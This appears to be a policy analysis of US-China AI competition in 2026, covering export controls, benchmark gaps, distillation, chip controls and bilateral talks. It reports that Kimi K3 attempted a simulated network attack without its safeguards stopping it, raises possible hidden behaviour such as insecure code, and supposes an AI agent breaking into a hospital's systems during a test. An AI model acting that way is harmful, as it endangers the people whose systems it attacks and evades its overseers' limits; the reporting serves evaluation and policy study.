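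#### Disagreement among agencies

The commerce ministry may have cared more about control, and the state planner and the science ministry more about developing the industry. Graylin had already suggested disagreement within the government as one reason for the conflicting signals in July. It could also explain why the October draft was milder than the summer proposals.

But the same agencies worked on both openness and restrictions. The state planner took part in the talks on restrictions and also published the plan to share AI with developing countries. The commerce ministry wrote the controls and the exemptions, the science ministry signed the announcement, and both ministries cited higher-level approval. Xi called for openness and control in the same speech. Companies' complaints could explain the milder text without any dispute inside the government. Agencies probably argued over details,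 as they do in most countries, but no public evidence shows that any of them opposed the policy as a whole.

#### Bargaining with Washington

Some of the timing suggests a response to the United States. The commerce ministry held its June meetings in the same month that Washington limited foreign access to Anthropic's models. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods after Xi visited the United States, and the October draft followed soon afterwards. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reported that the former American trade negotiator Wendy Cutler saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the trade truce was and warned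 that Washington might retaliate. 荣 also describes the list as a bargaining chip for talks on how to govern AI.

The AI controls would put little direct pressure on the United States, however, because American companies could still download Chinese open models and pay for access to closed ones, the main ways they use Chinese AI. Limits on the 12 solar technologies might be more useful in a negotiation, because China leads the world in making solar panels. The commerce ministry denied that it was aiming at any country. Governments usually deny this in such cases, but the design of the AI controls is consistent with the denial.

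Work on the draft also began in the first half of 2026, and Chinese officials had been investigating the Manus sale since January, so Washington's June controls may have influenced the text but cannot have started the process. The comment period ended four days before the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres on 19 November. Beijing could have issued the nearly finished list in reply, but no final list appeared in the next two weeks. Beijing may be saving it for later talks, and officials will learn from the registrations which foreign buyers depend on Chinese technology. For now, though, the draft is more useful for supervising Chinese companies than for putting pressure on American ones.

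## December 2026: the effect on competition with the United States

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model yet. It immediately did well on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). In Arena's broader text ranking, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

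A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published a much less flattering assessment of K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

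### How far behind Chinese models are

In its broadest recent comparison, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit all the results. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

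P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The size of the gap varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
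|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own report put V4-Pro level with American models released only two months earlier. Part of the difference between this assessment and CAISI's comes from CAISI's use of unpublished tests, which developers cannot train on, even by accident. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. Because CAISI is a US government agency, the similar figures from other evaluators make its findings more credible.

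Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by about four months in early 2026. Most of the leading open models were Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, so the second figure does not measure the gap between Chinese and American models.

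Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), it found that V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was longer on tasks with many steps. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that this longer lag may also be shrinking, because K3 solved part of a long-task benchmark on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

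Other organisations report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on Arena in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent.

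### Why the measures disagree

A percentage gap in ratings is almost meaningless by itself, because ratings like Arena's have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage gap would shrink even though no votes had changed. Suppose the best model is rated 1,500 and its rival 2.7 per cent lower, a gap of about 40 points. By the usual formula, voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That is a small advantage for someone who wants help with an email, and it doesn't measure whether either model can work for ten hours without supervision.

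Percentage gaps between models also shrink when a benchmark becomes too easy. V4-Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics because neither had much room left to improve. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 was the strongest American model, and K3 lost to it on about two-thirds of the benchmarks even though Moonshot had selected them.

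Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In early 2026 Epoch's gap between open and closed models was 8 points. The best models on its index have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch measured a lag of four months. The leading models had probably improved faster than their average, so each month of lag represented more points. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

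Release dates distort the figures too. The lag is longest the day before a major Chinese release and may be several months shorter the day after. Newer American models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, came out after V4-Pro and K3 were tested, so neither result measures the gap in December.

Customers need a model that is good enough for the job at an acceptable price. CAISI found that V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A company that summarises 250,000 customer calls a day would save about $900,000 a year by using a model that costs one cent less per summary, and it would gain nothing from a better model's skill at breaking into computer networks.

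### What Chinese developers expect

In January 2026 leading Chinese developers met in Beijing and discussed whether a Chinese company might overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, said the gap "may be widening". Justin Lin, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at "below 20 percent" and called even that very optimistic. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Lin blamed a lack of computing power available for research on the next generation of models. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more worried about a shortage of people willing to take risks.

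These estimates predate GLM-5.2 and K3, which did better than Tang's remark would suggest. But Lin was asked about overtaking American companies, and a developer can stay close behind them for years without overtaking them. Epoch found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American.

The doubts returned in the autumn. In October, DeepSeek researchers discussed how the lag behind the United States might grow to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies completely stopped them from learning from American models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported the discussion, and Parekh (2026) summarises the article in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*.

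### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competing models. A developer that breaks these terms may breach its contract, and American officials argue that some large-scale collection of answers is also theft of intellectual property.

The White House made the accusation formally before Trump's May visit to Beijing, in a science office memorandum that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", based mainly in China, to distil American models. After Moonshot released K3, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's models, and officials threatened an investigation and sanctions.

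China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, arguing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lack evidence and a legal basis. The spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and to areas where Chinese models already led the world. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

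The argument about timing does not rule out distillation. A Chinese company could hardly have distilled a model that came out two weeks before its own, but it could have used the previous version. The ministry also defended distillation as a common practice, which it would hardly need to do if its denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models were beyond doubt.

#### The evidence

The best public evidence that Chinese researchers use answers from American models comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. In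 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for coordinating groups of agents.

These papers establish that the practice is widespread, but they describe fairly small, openly reported projects. They cannot show that Moonshot copied Anthropic's answers on a large scale to build K3. Proving this would require account records or traces of Anthropic's answers in K3's output.

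According to The Decoder, K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers might well be strong in coding but weak at attacks that the original model's safeguards would stop it from demonstrating. But a developer with few chips might have given cybersecurity little attention, which would produce the same pattern.

Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation more aggressively. Parekh reports that their newer models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that these safeguards were partly why it delayed GLM-5.5, The Business Times reported. On 23 November, Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design made GLM-5.4 as good as models three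 or four times that size.

By DeepSeek's rough internal estimate, Chinese developers are three to six months behind American ones and would be nine months behind without distillation, which would mean distillation saves them three to six months. The researchers made the estimate before Washington restricted foreign data centres in November, so it should not include the effect of those restrictions. It is still a guess made inside one company and reported by journalists.

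An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people who knew the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months fits either view. That is a large part of a nine-month gap, but a company still needs skilled engineers and a strong model of its own to make use of another model's answers.

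Chinese and American officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended the technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but does not tell companies to use American models.

### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at times in 2025. In 2026, Parekh writes, Chinese models led the marketplace in tokens processed. These figures measure popularity among developers who compare models. They exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run Chinese models on their own servers.

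Two of those companies told Congress what they were doing. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and an AI assistant, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The third example is Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor.

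The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that US companies use Chinese open-weight models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, a combination no American open model offers. It describes open weights as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. The chairmen want the government to support American open models, find out where Chinese ones are running and punish illicit distillation. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

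*Joint Investigation Report* (2026), an announcement by the House Select Committee on China, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick used the same word to describe what Washington hoped to do to Chinese developers with Nvidia's chips.

The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid to remove. The comparison is more useful on cost than on control, because telephone companies depended on Huawei for repairs and updates, while Airbnb has its own copy of the weights, which nobody in China can switch off. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, which is expensive but much easier than replacing antennas across rural America.

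Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern, even for a company that runs the weights on its own servers. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss, for example in the security of the code they write.

Chinese developers earn less from foreign use than one might expect from the figures. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the developers nothing. China gains influence over tools and standards from such users, as well as engineers who know its models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told Liu that open models also protect a Chinese company against American sanctions, because people could keep using its products even if they could no longer deal with it.

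Chinese state media described the inquiry as political. In August, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted experts who warned that the inquiry would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right, since the main attraction of these models is their price.

### The argument over chip controls

#### The case for the controls

Supporters of the American controls rely on four premises:

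- Training a frontier model takes much more computing power than Chinese chips can now supply.
- China will need several years to make enough good chips of its own.
- The controls keep most of the best foreign chips away from Chinese developers.
- The extra months of American leadership are worth what the controls cost.

The evidence that China is short of advanced AI chips is strong. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips deliver more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year. Chinese engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and Chinese contacts expected a usable extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in roughly five years. Projections made for Congress show no Chinese chip matching Nvidia's H200 before 2028.

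The premise that the controls kept the chips out was the weakest. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research said in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) that many chips still entered China through the grey market and that companies could use others through foreign cloud services. She called the controls partly successful, mainly because they had made it harder for China to manufacture chips cheaply and in large numbers.

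Whether a lead of several months is worth the downsides depends on how the leader uses it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American leadership is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His argument makes sense if American companies use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with an open model, but otherwise the lead only delays the problem.

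#### The case against them

Critics start from the market that the controls create:

- Chinese companies would rather buy Nvidia's chips than Chinese ones.
- By blocking those purchases, Washington gives Huawei and its competitors customers they would otherwise have lost.
- These customers provide money and find faults, so Chinese chips improve.
- Eventually China no longer needs Nvidia, and the United States loses both the sales and the power to withhold supply.

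Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology, told Zheng that the controls had failed in many ways and had reduced the money American companies could spend on research. Graylin accepts that the controls do hurt Chinese laboratories, but thinks tightening them further will achieve less and less. A company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may never switch back, even if Washington reverses its rules.

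Beijing's behaviour supports only part of this argument. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed them, so they clearly wanted the protected market that critics describe. But the United States could not have prevented that market simply by selling chips, since Beijing would have kept many of them out itself. Larger American sales might still have made Beijing's policy harder to maintain, because developers would have complained more about being kept from buying available chips.

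The two sides disagree most about what limits Chinese chip production. The controls help Huawei if it mainly lacks customers. If it lacks factories, memory and foreign machines instead, extra customers raise its prices and profits but add few chips. In late 2026 Chinese factories could not meet existing demand, which favours supporters of the controls for now. High profits could pay for new factories later, but controls on chipmaking equipment make those harder to build. The critics therefore have a much stronger case against restricting chip sales than against restricting sales of chipmaking equipment.

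| What to watch | Would favour supporters | Would favour critics |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip production | Factories and memory still limit it in 2028 | Huawei makes chips as good as the H200 in large numbers before then |
| The gap between models | It grows to nine months or more and stays there | It stays at four to eight months without foreign data centres |
| Beijing's treatment of Nvidia | It keeps refusing chips that Washington allows | It lets developers buy freely, and they choose Nvidia |
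| Other countries' purchases | They keep buying Nvidia's systems | They switch to Huawei's |

Even clear results will be hard to interpret, because if the gap grows in 2027, both sides will be able to name a cause that suits them. American investors put about 23 times as much private money into AI as Chinese investors do, according to the Stanford figures that Fudan University cites, and that alone might keep American companies ahead. American companies also tightened their defences against distillation two months before Washington restricted foreign data centres.

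### Do Beijing's measures help its developers?

State investment has probably helped. It gave DeepSeek about 28 billion yuan in its second funding round, when Chinese founders had little access to American capital and computing was becoming more expensive. Liang kept control of the company, so the main known drawback is that some foreign customers are suspicious of it.

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips slows China's model developers, though the effect was hard to see for much of 2026 because they could rent the same or better chips abroad. Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing that way, Parekh reports, and has since cancelled a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. The refusal slows developers more now that Washington has restricted this route. 快科技 estimates that a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 30,000 H200s. At that rate, the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong in November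 could train 20 such models at once, if China had somewhere to install them. If Beijing leaves the chips there in 2027, it will be putting its chipmakers' growth ahead of its model developers' speed.

That may be a reasonable choice for a government that expects Washington to cut off supplies again. Orders from Alibaba and Tencent could make Chinese chips good enough for the models of 2029 or 2030. But the developers lose time immediately, and the benefit depends on factories and machines that China does not yet have.

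Nobody has measured the effect of the travel approvals. They may keep some trade secrets and engineers in China. They also make it harder for researchers to hear about new work before publication, meet customers or recruit abroad, and they are unlikely to encourage the risk-taking that Yao thought Chinese AI lacked. K3 came out less than two months after the first reports of the approvals, too soon for them to have influenced it. Any damage would appear slowly, as people choose where to work.

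Beijing's measures have so far probably slowed frontier training more than they have sped it up, because the leading companies are shorter of chips than of money. Smaller developers, which do not train the largest models and have more trouble finding investors, may benefit on balance.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks stopped after Trump returned to office, and in May 2026 he and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them.

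Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He said Beijing was willing to talk because the Americans were ahead. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that on 20 September he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive.

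Six days later the governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Bessent said in November that they would also compare how they test advanced models before release. They did not commit to slowing development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

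The channel still lacks much of what it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after a warning. Suppose an AI agent made by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, American officials would have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, knowing that a report would reveal a weakness in a leading model and might invite retaliation.

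Graylin's Chinese contacts said most often that they wanted Washington to remove companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from its restriction lists. The request did not include Huawei because the company regards its listing as permanent. The contacts thought access to TSMC was more achievable than access to extreme ultraviolet machines. Several supported an international standard for safety testing, perhaps linked to the United Nations, but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.

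Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on foreign data centres took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI that always stays under human control. Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

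Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese readout mentions human control but no military agreement. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the future of the tariff truce is also on the agenda.
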